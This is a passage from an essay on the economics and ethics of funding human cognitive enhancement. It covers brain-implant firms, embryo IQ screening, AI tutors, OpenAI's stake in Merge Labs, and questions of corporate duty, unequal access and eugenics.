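| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | Nothing yet |
| Science Corporation | $703 million | Sight loss from macular degeneration, in Europe |
| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | Monitoring and stimulating patients' brains for up to 30 days, in the US |
| Synchron | $325 million | Nothing yet |
| Merge Labs, part-owned by OpenAI | $252 million | Nothing yet |
| Neuracle | $127 million | Impaired hand function, in China |

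Neuralink received permission in November 2026 to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to support an application for approval. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible, and that the implant remains unapproved. PRIMA, an eye chip from the company Science, lets people with advanced macular degeneration read letters and words again. Science is seeking US approval for it through a route for rare conditions.

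China was the first country to bring a brain implant to market. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that a patient in Shanghai whose hand had been impaired for ten years received Neuracle's device in July 2026, four months after regulators approved it. Chinese companies in the field had raised 9.37 billion yuan (roughly $1.4 billion) by May. Some of the newer money comes from state-backed funds, including a national one with a 20-year life, so these investors can wait longer for a return than most venture capitalists. Liu notes that developers still have to reduce costs and work out how hospitals, insurers and patients will share the bill.

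### Where the $400 billion comes from

Investors often hear that the American market for brain interfaces could be worth $400 billion. Alexander's *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* repeated this in June 2026. The figure comes from an October 2024 Morgan Stanley report and is a "total addressable market", meaning what sellers would earn if every suitable customer bought the product.

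Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Report* (2024) explains how the bank reached its $400 billion estimate. About 9.7 million Americans have a condition that an implant might treat, which works out at about $41,000 each. People with severe impairments, such as lost use of their arms, account for $80 billion. The other $320 billion comes from a group that includes people with strokes, epilepsy and depression, whom the bank didn't expect companies to reach on a significant scale until around 2040.

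The bank's forecast of actual sales is far lower. It expected slightly under 270,000 implants between 2030 and 2045, bringing in a little over $12 billion, or 3 per cent of the headline figure. In the trade editorial *Guarded Exuberance*, Cavuoto picked out the total revenue expected through 2035, which is $1.5 billion. Investors have already put almost three times that into the companies in the index.

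Morgan Stanley's $400 billion figure includes no healthy customers, so it isn't evidence that demand for enhancement is large or small. The bank expected interfaces to spread into gaming and augmented reality eventually, but its *AI Brain Implant Shows Breakthrough Potential* (2023) described devices for the general population as "still some way from reality".

Price might not be the main obstacle. Benjamin Rapoport, a co-founder of Precision Neuroscience, expects an implant to cost six figures, according to EMEA Tribune's *Inside a $400 billion bet on the brain-computer interface revolution*. He thinks the price is worth it for a young patient who regains 35 years of working life. A healthy engineer on $150,000 a year would recover a $150,000 fee over 35 years if the implant raised their earnings by about 3 per cent, ignoring interest and the risks of surgery. Plenty of ambitious people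 would buy such an implant, but nobody can sell them one because no interface has yet improved a healthy person's reasoning.

### What embryo scores cost, and who buys them

Embryo screening is different, because companies already sell it by promising higher intelligence. Nucleus Genomics charged $5,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos when the service launched in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits*. Its rival Herasight charges $50,000. A comment on *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* mentions a Herasight product that covers only health for about $20,000. Parents must also pay for IVF, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a cycle in the US.

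*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives Herasight's claimed gain as six to nine IQ points, while Nucleus estimates about seven from ten embryos. If both claims are accurate, a point costs about $830 from Nucleus and between $5,600 and $8,300 from Herasight. Both packages also cover disease risks, so these aren't true prices for intelligence, but a gap this wide suggests that customers can't easily compare what they are buying.

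I found no published revenue figures for the screening companies, but they say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Even if 900 couples had each paid $50,000, sales to date would total $45 million, and the real figure is probably much lower. By comparison, Genomic Prediction, the laboratory that supplies Nucleus with embryo data, has tested more than 120,000 couples, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025). Radar Digital reports that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has backed Nucleus, so investors evidently expect growth.

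Many of these customers want healthy children more than clever ones. Michigan Public interviewed a client with type 1 diabetes who hopes not to pass it on, and another who has seen what Alzheimer's does to people. The second man also wants the smartest children possible and finds it "hard to imagine not wanting" to be a little sharper. If he is typical, intelligence scores help sell a health product. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) similarly describes the Nucleus service as a screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases that also predicts traits, "even intelligence".

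### Pills and private lessons

Caffeine is the most popular cognitive enhancer in the world, and its buyers can feel it working within the hour. Prescription stimulants are also popular, with just under 4 million people in the US government's 2023 national drug survey saying they had misused one in the past year. Compton and colleagues found in 2018, using earlier years of the same survey, that 56 per cent of adults who misused stimulants did so mainly to stay alert or concentrate. However, 57 per cent had got them free from friends or relatives, so the drugs' popularity shows that people want enhancement more than it shows that they will pay for it.

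Supplement sales are better evidence of willingness to pay, though they also show that people will buy products that haven't been shown to work. The Global Council on Brain Health, convened by the American retirees' organisation AARP, put worldwide sales of brain-health supplements at $3 billion in 2016 and advised people not to take them. One of the best known is Prevagen, a memory pill containing a protein first found in jellyfish. Its maker had sold $165 million worth by mid-2015, although its own trial of about 200 older adults showed no overall benefit over a placebo. The US Federal Trade Commission and New York State sued in 2017, but a court did not order the company to stop claiming that the pill improves memory until December 2024.

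Families already spend heavily on teaching. South Korean parents spent 29.2 trillion won, about $20 billion, on private lessons for schoolchildren in 2024. Some of that money buys understanding and some buys an advantage in university admissions, but the total doesn't show how much goes to each. AI could provide something similar for very little money. Khan Academy, an educational charity, has offered its AI tutor to American parents for $4 a month. At that price, a tutor would take up only a tiny share of what families already spend, although parents may not pay extra for versions that make a child do the reasoning.

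### What people say they would accept

The most useful survey on brain implants dates from November 2021, when the Pew Research Center asked roughly 10,000 American adults about chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. But 77 per cent favoured implants that help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured using them against mental decline in old age. This preference for treatment over enhancement matches what the companies have chosen to develop.

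Still, 20 per cent, or about 50 million Americans, said they would want such a chip themselves. That would be enough for an enormous business if even a tenth of them meant it. But the question described a device that works and gave no price, so people who said yes may still refuse the surgery.

Attitudes to embryo selection also depend on its purpose. In a 2024 survey by Furrer and colleagues, 77 per cent approved of screening embryos for physical diseases, but 36 per cent approved of screening for behavioural traits. Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen their embryos, safely and for free, to slightly raise their child's chance of attending a top college. About 38 per cent said they would probably do it, and 28 per cent said they would probably use gene editing for the same purpose.

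AI help with learning meets less resistance, at least among the young. When Pew surveyed American teenagers in late 2024, 26 per cent had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share a year earlier. More than half thought it acceptable to use it for researching a new topic, but only 18 per cent thought so for writing essays. Many teenagers therefore already see a difference between getting help with learning and having the work done for them.

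### No clear route for healthy customers

Regulators don't forbid enhancement outright. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect a function of the body, so an implant for better memory would need approval much as an implant for paralysis does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved products for healthy people, including breast implants and Botox for frown lines.

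The FDA has to weigh benefits against risks, and it has no settled view of how much extra reasoning ability would justify opening a healthy person's skull, or which test should measure it. A company would have to spend years negotiating those questions, and competitors could then follow the same path at lower cost. The questions are easier to answer for a device that treats ALS. The European Union has rules for non-medical devices that stimulate the brain through the skull, but it puts these devices in its strictest risk class. China's regulator issued principles for classifying brain-interface products in June 2026, according to *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026), but they concern medical devices.

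Companies can reach the enhancement market indirectly, by getting FDA approval for a drug or implant as a medical treatment. American doctors may then generally use it for other purposes, which is how some healthy adults get stimulants. However, the manufacturer can't advertise those uses, and insurers are unlikely to pay for them.

Embryo scores largely avoid these rules. As TBPN Digest explains, Nucleus stays out of the FDA's device category by never recommending which embryo to implant and by presenting its trait predictions as non-diagnostic. This let Nucleus start selling quickly, but it also means that no regulator has checked whether the IQ predictions are accurate.

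### When buyers can't tell what works

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the same argument could apply to embryo scores. Suppose half the tests on sale are worth $10,000 to a couple, the other half are worthless, and only the companies can tell which are which. A careful couple will pay at most $5,000. If the research behind a good test costs $7,000 per customer, the honest companies lose money and leave, and only the worthless tests remain.

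The real market shows some signs of this problem. Herasight has accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions. According to The Biotech Times, the advertising watchdog that criticised Nucleus's IQ claims also found that the company had overstated its accuracy on disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus disputes the findings. Parents cannot settle the matter by looking at their own child, because they must wait years to learn how clever the child is and can never compare the child with those the other embryos would have become.

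Researchers can test an IQ score better than parents can. They can already check it on adult siblings, and an independent body could publish the results for every company. They could also run a trial that randomly decides whether the clinic uses the score for each couple. About 70 children in each group would usually be enough to detect a seven-point gain, but a four-point gain would take more than 200. It would be hard to find couples who would agree to this, and a reliable result would then take perhaps ten years.

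Thinking tools produce results sooner, but their effect on the user's own abilities is also hard to judge. Someone who uses one to write an essay knows at once that the essay is finished, but can't tell whether relying on the tool has made them a worse writer. In 2016 the company behind Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived customers about the games' benefits at work and school. Lumosity had attracted millions of users by then, so sustained demand is poor evidence that a product works.

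### Which products could pay for their own research

AI tutors and other thinking tools have the best commercial prospects. They are cheap to supply, customers pay every month, and a developer can test a change on thousands of users within weeks. The revenue can pay for studies of whether using the tool improves people's reasoning when they work without it, even if sales don't depend on the results.

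Sales of medical interfaces could eventually pay for better electrodes and decoding, if insurers agree to cover the devices, and some of that work might later help healthy people. Dina reports that the company Science is spending part of its new funding on an implant that joins engineered neurons to the brain's own circuits, which resembles the neuron-to-neuron connections TsviBT considers promising. But insurers won't pay for research into which connections would make a healthy mathematician better at mathematics.

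Embryo-screening companies could afford to improve their scores, especially since they use the same genetic databases to predict disease. But TsviBT guesses that strong reproductive methods would need $200 million to $1 billion, which sales of at most tens of millions of dollars wouldn't cover. Fertility patients might pay for one part of this work, making eggs from ordinary cells, because it would give them a baby within a year or so.

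Stimulants and supplements make money, but very little of it is likely to fund research on healthy people. The common stimulants are off patent, so a company that paid for a large trial would help its competitors sell the same drugs, and a supplement maker might learn that its product does nothing. Repeated selection in cultured cells, gene editing in adult brains and added brain tissue have no customers for enhancement, so anyone who wants them for that purpose will have to pay for the research long before there is anything to sell.

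## Would the profit motive pay for the right research?

A frontier developer might fund augmentation that has no customers yet if the results would help it sell AI. Whether they would depends on how people with sharper minds would use AI. Augmentation could be a complement to chatbots, raising their value as ink does for printers, or a substitute, lowering their value as margarine does for butter.

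### When a sharper customer buys more AI

A headset that let people send requests by thought would make AI easier to use, so it would probably raise sales. Teaching people to do their own statistics might lower sales, but the effect is hard to predict because people who learn statistics may also take on more ambitious work. Suppose a biologist makes ten requests to an AI for each study, and a statistics course cuts this to five. If she still does four studies a year, her requests fall from 40 to 20. If the course gives her the confidence to do ten, they rise to 50. The developer sells more only if the course more than doubles the number of studies she does.

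How a developer charges also matters. On a flat subscription, a customer who asks less costs less to serve, and the developer loses money only if she cancels. If it charges by use, it loses revenue each time she works something out for herself. Altman has said he sees a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like electricity or water, though he also wants it to be too cheap to meter. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, accuses companies of dumbing people down and then trying to "sell smarts back to us". It offers no evidence that anyone planned this, but no plan would be needed, because a company that charges by use and looks only at sales will tend to keep whatever makes customers ask more, including features that stop them learning.

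The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on how AI could make people economically irrelevant, is more hopeful about the market. It urges companies to build tools that keep people involved in production, including non-invasive brain interfaces that would help them direct AI. Its commercial example is Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge and was the fastest-growing AI start-up at the time. The series accepts that people will eventually lose this role, but it expected AI to need almost seven years to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent success. In spring 2026, the Mythos preview could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate. At METR's latest doubling time, AI would reach month-long tasks less than two years later. Once an AI does a whole job better alone, making its human partner cleverer no longer improves the result, so the developer loses this reason to pay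 for augmentation.

### Why companies may prefer to replace people

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the market gives companies too much reason to automate human work and too little to augment people. The trap is a society in which machines can replace most workers, who therefore lose their bargaining power and have no way to regain it. He thinks technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers are all tempted to automate. Technologists like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace a person with a machine on one task and easily measure the saving, and labour is usually their biggest cost.

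Tax policy adds to the temptation to automate. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first brings in payroll taxes and its workers' income taxes. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

His point about job training applies most directly to cognitive augmentation. A company that trains a worker may get only a fraction of the benefit, because the worker can take the skill to a competitor. Similarly, a developer owns any improvement it makes to its model, but a person whose mind it improves can go and work for a rival. Market Design's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed in Newsweek* (2025) describes an interview in which Brynjolfsson still believed that augmentation could create more value than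 automation. It could do so without attracting more investment, partly because much of the value goes to people other than the investor.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models another reason why companies might automate too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten firms sell to one another's workers. Each firm can save $30,000 a year by replacing a worker who spends $40,000, divided equally among the ten. A firm that replaces its worker loses only $4,000 in sales, so it goes ahead. But if all ten do this, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000 in sales, so they all end up poorer. The result depends on the owners spending much less of their gains on the firms' products than the workers would have spent, and on the workers not finding other jobs.

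The way AI is tested may be another, simpler cause. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that benchmarks and leaderboards steer AI research, and proposes new ones that would measure how much people and AI gain from working together. A laboratory that competes on tests of AI working alone has little reason to care whether its users think better.

Recent employment data fit part of Brynjolfsson's account. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The declines were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements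 workers. The researchers stress that the data do not show that AI caused the difference, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The data also describe how employers use AI, so they can't show whether developers invest too little in augmentation.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that economists have hardly tested it. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the worker who operated it and displaced several others. In an Amazon warehouse, it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. Brynjolfsson partly concedes this in a note, saying that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice. He therefore prefers broad training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies.

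The difficulty is less serious for cognitive augmentation, because researchers can test what people can do without the tool. But Brynjolfsson's concept of augmentation also covers much more than improving cognition. One of his examples is a bulldozer, which makes a worker far more productive but no better at thinking. Even if companies stopped favouring automation, they might still mostly sell tools that help people do more mental work without improving their thinking.

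### What a profitable project leaves out

In an invented example, a research project costs $100 million and would create $1 billion of value for society. If a company published the results for anyone to use, it might capture 5 per cent of that value, or $50 million, and lose $50 million on the project. If it could tie the results to its own AI model, it might capture 15 per cent, or $150 million, and make a profit of $50 million. The research is equally valuable to society either way, but a company seeking profit would fund it only if it expected to capture more than 10 per cent of that value.

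These percentages are not unusually low. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 per cent of the social gains from their innovations as profit above a normal return.

Tying the research to one model will often make it less valuable too, because people who use other models can't benefit. Suppose the tied version creates only $700 million of value. The company captures 15 per cent, or $105 million, and makes a profit of $5 million. Society gains $600 million after costs, compared with $900 million from the open version. The tied version is much better than nothing, and forbidding it would be foolish. But a grant of slightly more than $55 million would make the open version more profitable for the company and create another $300 million of value.

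Delay can rule out even the tied version. If the company wants a return of 10 per cent a year, the $150 million is worth only about $22 million today if it arrives after twenty years. Any method that starts with an embryo faces roughly this delay.

Preventive research has a different problem, because it is hard to charge people for preventing a harm. Students who keep their ability to write an argument won't know that a study of deskilling protected them, so they won't pay for it. The study might even cost the developer money if it found that a popular feature was doing damage. Public tests of whether a product improves reasoning would also be hard to profit from. They would benefit every honest company and every customer, but whoever paid for them would get only a small part of the benefit.

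### OpenAI and Merge Labs

OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs, announced on 15 January 2026, is a real decision to compare with the invented one. OpenAI's stated reason was that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, which is almost a definition of a complement. The company also expects AI to help with the research and to interpret the noisy brain signals that an interface picks up.

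OpenAI was the largest investor in Merge Labs' $252 million round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that how much OpenAI contributed is unknown. Other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve. Merge was reportedly valued at about $850 million, according to TechInformed. At that price, the new investors would own between 23 and 30 per cent of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes their money.

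Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* gives the fullest account of the company's origins. Two of the scientists who co-founded Merge, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, had previously co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound interfaces and mostly studied mental health disorders. Norman came to think a start-up could bring the technology to more people. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, already ran an identity-verification project that Altman backed. Blania says he became convinced that people would need a device to help them imagine and understand more, and that this was "equally important as AGI itself".

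The technology is at an early stage. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, and Merge hopes to add proteins to neurons that would make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. It hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy seems likely, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Merge plans to start with patients and eventually sell to the public, and says it is thinking in decades.

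The founders' motives seem mixed. Blania's sound sincere, and someone who only wanted quick profits would be unlikely to choose such a scientifically risky project. Customers may have their own motives. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says that Silicon Valley investors expect AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to use it.

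The direction of the research is clearer than the motives. Before the launch, Altman said he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and that he might want a device that only reads the brain, according to Research & Development World. Such a device would make it easier for a customer to give ChatGPT instructions, but it wouldn't help her reason. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention research into which changes to the brain would make a healthy person think better. It also doesn't say that Merge's device will work only with OpenAI's models, so it is too early to call the device the tied version in the example.

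Merge is also evidence that the profit motive can fund slow research, contrary to the simplest complaint about it. Investors will wait if they expect to own something very valuable. They may pay for work that TsviBT wants, such as better ways of delivering genes to neurons throughout the brain. Whether other researchers could use the result would depend on what Merge published and how it licensed its patents.

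### Altman on both sides of the deal

Altman co-founded Merge and runs OpenAI, which invested in it. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he would not put money into Merge, but a co-founder can own shares without buying them. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether he took part in the decision to invest.

OpenAI's general safeguards against conflicts of interest are hard to judge from outside. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. According to its letter, the new board created an audit committee to review possible conflicts after Altman's return in 2023, but OpenAI disclosed no details. The letter is about other investments and doesn't mention Merge. Its main example is Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. He reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest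 about $500 million in Helion at a price that would have raised the company's value more than sixfold.

Altman testified that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When asked, he said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. An executive who steps aside only at those points can still suggest or shape a deal. If OpenAI handled its investment in Merge the same way, the investment would be weak evidence that its board had compared Merge with other kinds of augmentation and found it the best.

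Merge's launch announcement promised safe, accessible technology that protects privacy. Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs* notes that the announcement specified no governance structures or technical safeguards, which leaves open how much control a company would have over its users' neural devices.

### Does it matter why a company pays?

On a view that judges actions by their outcomes, a company's motive doesn't change how good its research is. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning person does right even if he only hopes to be paid. Motives would still help predict what a company will do next. A rescuer who wants payment may walk past a drowning person who has no money, and a company that wants sales will drop its research when the sales disappear.

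Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who could easily be cheated, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did what duty required, but that his action had no moral worth, since he didn't do it because it was right. A developer that funded augmentation research only for profit would likewise deserve no moral credit, but the people it owed the research to could not complain that they hadn't received it.

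Most companies, like most people, act from several motives at once. The philosopher Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that, on one reading of Kant, such an act can still have moral worth if a sense of duty was present and would have been enough by itself. This gives a practical test for companies. A developer that rejects the open version in the example and accepts the tied one is acting for profit. If it also funds the open version, at a loss of $50 million, it has some other motive, though that might be a wish for good publicity.

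Whether profitable funding discharges a duty depends on where the duty comes from. A company that promised to fund a laboratory keeps its promise even if it profits from the laboratory. But a duty to repair harm requires whoever caused the harm to bear the cost. If a driver breaks your leg and then sells you a wheelchair at a profit, he hasn't compensated you, however good the wheelchair is. Similarly, a developer that had weakened its users' skills would owe them a remedy, and selling them a premium tutor wouldn't fulfill that duty.

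A general duty to help also requires the company to contribute something that others would not have provided anyway. If other investors would have filled Merge's round without OpenAI, OpenAI's money changed little, and its help with AI models may have been the larger contribution. A company that happened to help people while pursuing only sales would still not fulfil Kant's imperfect duty, because it would not have made their happiness one of its aims.

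### Whose money is it?

Directors could reply that they may not spend shareholders' money to fulfil a duty. Milton Friedman thought that a manager who used profits for social causes was in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, though no one had elected him. Shareholders who wanted to support augmentation could give their own money. Friedman allowed spending that served the company's long-term interest, so he would not have objected to the Merge investment if it was a sensible bet.

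American law is more permissive than this. In 1919 a Michigan court made Henry Ford's company pay a large dividend after he talked of using its profits to benefit workers and customers. But in 1953 a New Jersey court upheld a manufacturer's $1,500 gift to Princeton University over shareholders' objections. The law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, expressly allows gifts for scientific and educational purposes, and courts mainly ask whether the amount is reasonable. A large frontier developer could easily defend a $100 million grant.

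The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a good answer to Friedman in 2017. They argued that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, including their moral concerns, and that shareholders can't always act on those concerns separately. Anyone can donate to an embryo-research laboratory, so Friedman's advice works well enough there. But no shareholder can redesign a chatbot to make students reason. This is another reason to expect more of developers on thinking tools than on genetics.

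R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder theory goes further. In *Strategic Management* (1984), he asked managers to consider everyone who can affect the company or is affected by it, including employees, customers and communities. This removes Friedman's objection, but it doesn't show that augmentation should get the money. Almost everyone has a stake in advanced AI, and many would rather have lower prices, safer models or a tax cut.

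OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. The law protects a director's choice if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. So a board could fund augmentation at a loss, provided it could connect the project to the company's purpose. A director with a stake in the laboratory receiving the money couldn't rely on this protection, because the choice wouldn't be disinterested.

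However, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person whose reasoning has suffered from using a chatbot has no claim under these rules, and a board that never considered augmentation would be unlikely to face a lawsuit over it.

Who appoints the directors may matter more than what the law allows them to do. A non-profit board still controls OpenAI, but Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that its new members are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public leaves outside shareholders with almost no power. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's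 stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80 per cent of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

Investors who buy Anthropic's shares on these terms can hardly complain that its directors are spending money on a public purpose without their consent. They could still sell, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for computing power. But Anthropic's leaders would struggle to argue that shareholders had prevented them from funding augmentation.

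## Who could be harmed or left out by company-funded enhancement?

Even if a developer's directors approve the grant and the research succeeds, some people could end up worse off, including those who can't afford the enhancement, those who would rather refuse it, children who had no say, and patients whose implant maker goes bankrupt. These objections matter even to people who think developers ought to pay, because nobody can have a duty to do something wrong.

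### Unequal access

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than other people. Standing on a chair at a concert improves your view only while everyone else stays on the floor. Intelligence is partly positional, because it helps people win jobs and university places that other people then don't get. But intelligence also helps a doctor make better diagnoses, and her patients benefit however clever other doctors are.

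In an invented example, twenty equally able people, half of them rich, apply for ten jobs that pay $20,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. The rich applicants buy an enhancement and win eight of the jobs. A poor applicant's chance of getting a job falls from 50 to 20 per cent, so poor applicants lose an average of $6,000 a year each. The eight enhanced workers each create an extra $5,000 a year for customers, or $40,000 in total.

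If a developer subsidised the enhancement for the poor applicants, all the applicants would have an even chance again. All ten workers hired would be enhanced, so customers' gain would rise to $50,000. But if each enhancement costs $3,000 a year to provide, treating all twenty applicants costs $60,000, more than customers gain. Open licensing, which lets any company use the patents and data, could help if competitors then found a cheaper method. At $1,000 each, treating all twenty would cost $20,000, much less than customers gain.

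Couples offered free embryo scores would still have to pay for IVF, which starts at around $15,000 a cycle, according to D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring*. It also reports that Orchid, which screens only for disease, charges $2,500 per embryo, so a couple with ten embryos would save $25,000 if scoring were free. The scores work less well for couples without European ancestry, so a developer that wanted fair access would also have to pay for more diverse genetic data.

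Martschenko and Trejo, in *Emerging embryo selection technologies are currently little more than snake oil*, worry that unequal access could give existing social inequalities a biological basis. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told D'Agostino that selection would have no lasting genetic effect unless the wealthy married only one another. That is some reassurance about the distant future, but unenhanced children could still lose university places to enhanced classmates in the meantime. Selection with today's scores gives an advantage of a few IQ points at most, but the 50-point gain that TsviBT hopes for would be enormous.

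Defenders can reply that many technologies, such as mobile phones, start out expensive and become cheap because early buyers pay for their development. IVF is a less encouraging precedent, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and many families still can't afford the treatment. Defenders also say that banning a benefit because only some people can afford it helps nobody. This is true of the shared benefit, but a ban would help the poor applicants in the example get jobs.

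TsviBT assumes, partly on moral grounds, that augmentation would be open to everyone. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT sees a strong moral reason to share an effective method, though not an absolute duty to share it immediately, and thinks withholding it would justifiably cause conflict. The reason is stronger for reproductive genetics because parents already use it to reduce disease risks. But TsviBT expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development, and the assumption leaves open who would pay for it, which a developer's grant could do.

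### Pressure to enhance

If nineteen of twenty applicants are enhanced, the one who refuses might see her chance of a job fall to 20 per cent. It would make sense for her to pay $3,000 to avoid losing $6,000, even though all twenty would be better off if none of them had to pay. Competition would pressure her to enhance even if no employer demanded it.

In its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls on governments to ensure that workers use neurotechnology only if they opt in, that they can opt out at any time, and that they and their representatives have a say in how employers introduce it. Rules like these could stop an employer from requiring a brain-reading headset. But if headsets improve performance, the rules couldn't easily prevent workers who decline them from losing promotions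 to colleagues who wear them.

The best reply to the worry that workers would be pressured to accept enhancement is that people already face pressure to acquire skills. Most office jobs require literacy and a computer, and few people think it was wrong to spread either. This is a good defence of thinking tools, which are cheap and which workers can switch off when they go home, but a poor defence of implants, which require surgery.

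An AI developer can reasonably ask its safety staff to try a new reasoning tool during working hours, but not an implant, because they might doubt that they could refuse without harming their careers. A developer that funds implant trials should recruit volunteers from outside the company.

### Adults who choose, and children who can't

Adults can weigh the risks of an implant and refuse it, but their consent may be less informed than it looks. In *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026) warn that participants may focus on short-term benefits and have trouble remembering what will happen after the trial. They recommend revisiting consent throughout a study. For the first human trials, they would favour people who are comfortable with their present condition and expect no direct benefit, which is almost the opposite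 of a healthy volunteer who hopes to become much more intelligent.

Children can't consent to genetic enhancement, just as they can't consent to vaccination or school. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that parents must leave a child an open future, with important choices still to make. Higher intelligence would usually give a child more choices, so Feinberg's principle doesn't rule out enhancing it.

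A better objection is that parents don't know what else they are choosing. Henrich points out that the variants in any polygenic score also influence many traits nobody has measured. D'Agostino cites a survey in which more than 3,700 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, reported more anxiety, allergies and asthma than the general population. That is weak evidence, because people who join Mensa may differ from other clever people. But not knowing the variants' other effects is a real problem, and larger genetic studies could reduce it.

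A person whose parents had her edited as an embryo might reasonably say that she would have been healthier if they had left the embryo alone. A person who grew from a selected embryo can't easily make a similar complaint, because she would not exist if her parents had chosen another. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. D'Agostino reports that the embryos did not have the mutation he intended, and that the girls can pass on the changes he did make. Nobody can reverse those changes, whereas surgeons can sometimes remove an implant.

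### Is it eugenics?

In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people and Nazi Germany about 400,000, in the name of better heredity. Critics of genetic enhancement object to the coercion and to the belief behind it that some people are worth more because of their genes. They fear that selling embryo scores for intelligence will make this belief respectable again. *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*, from the University of Oxford, describes a warning from young geneticists who want their field to confront its eugenic past, partly because companies now sell embryo selection for IQ.

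Defenders answer that the great wrong of eugenics was using state power to impose one ideal on everybody. Nicholas Agar, before he turned to the dangers of radical enhancement, defended a "liberal eugenics" in which parents make their own choices and the state stays neutral. A couple who choose among their own embryos are not sterilising anybody, and other couples can choose differently or not at all.

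Private choices can reshape a population. China limited most families to one child but never told them to have boys, and D'Agostino reports that the country now has over 30 million more men than women. In Denmark, the number of children born with Down syndrome halved after the government offered free screening to all pregnant women in 2004. People with a condition that becomes rare may lose support and company, even if the parents all chose freely and for good reasons and no single couple's decision caused the loss.

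Funding can also weaken the distinction between parental choice and official policy. Subsidies are the obvious remedy for unequal access, but a developer that pays only for intelligence scores is encouraging parents to have one kind of child. If it pays because the world needs more geniuses to solve alignment, it is pursuing a goal for the population regardless of what particular parents want. Parents could still refuse, so this would be far less serious than forced sterilisation. A developer could reduce the problem by funding general methods, letting parents decide which traits to consider, and not rewarding them for choosing intelligence.

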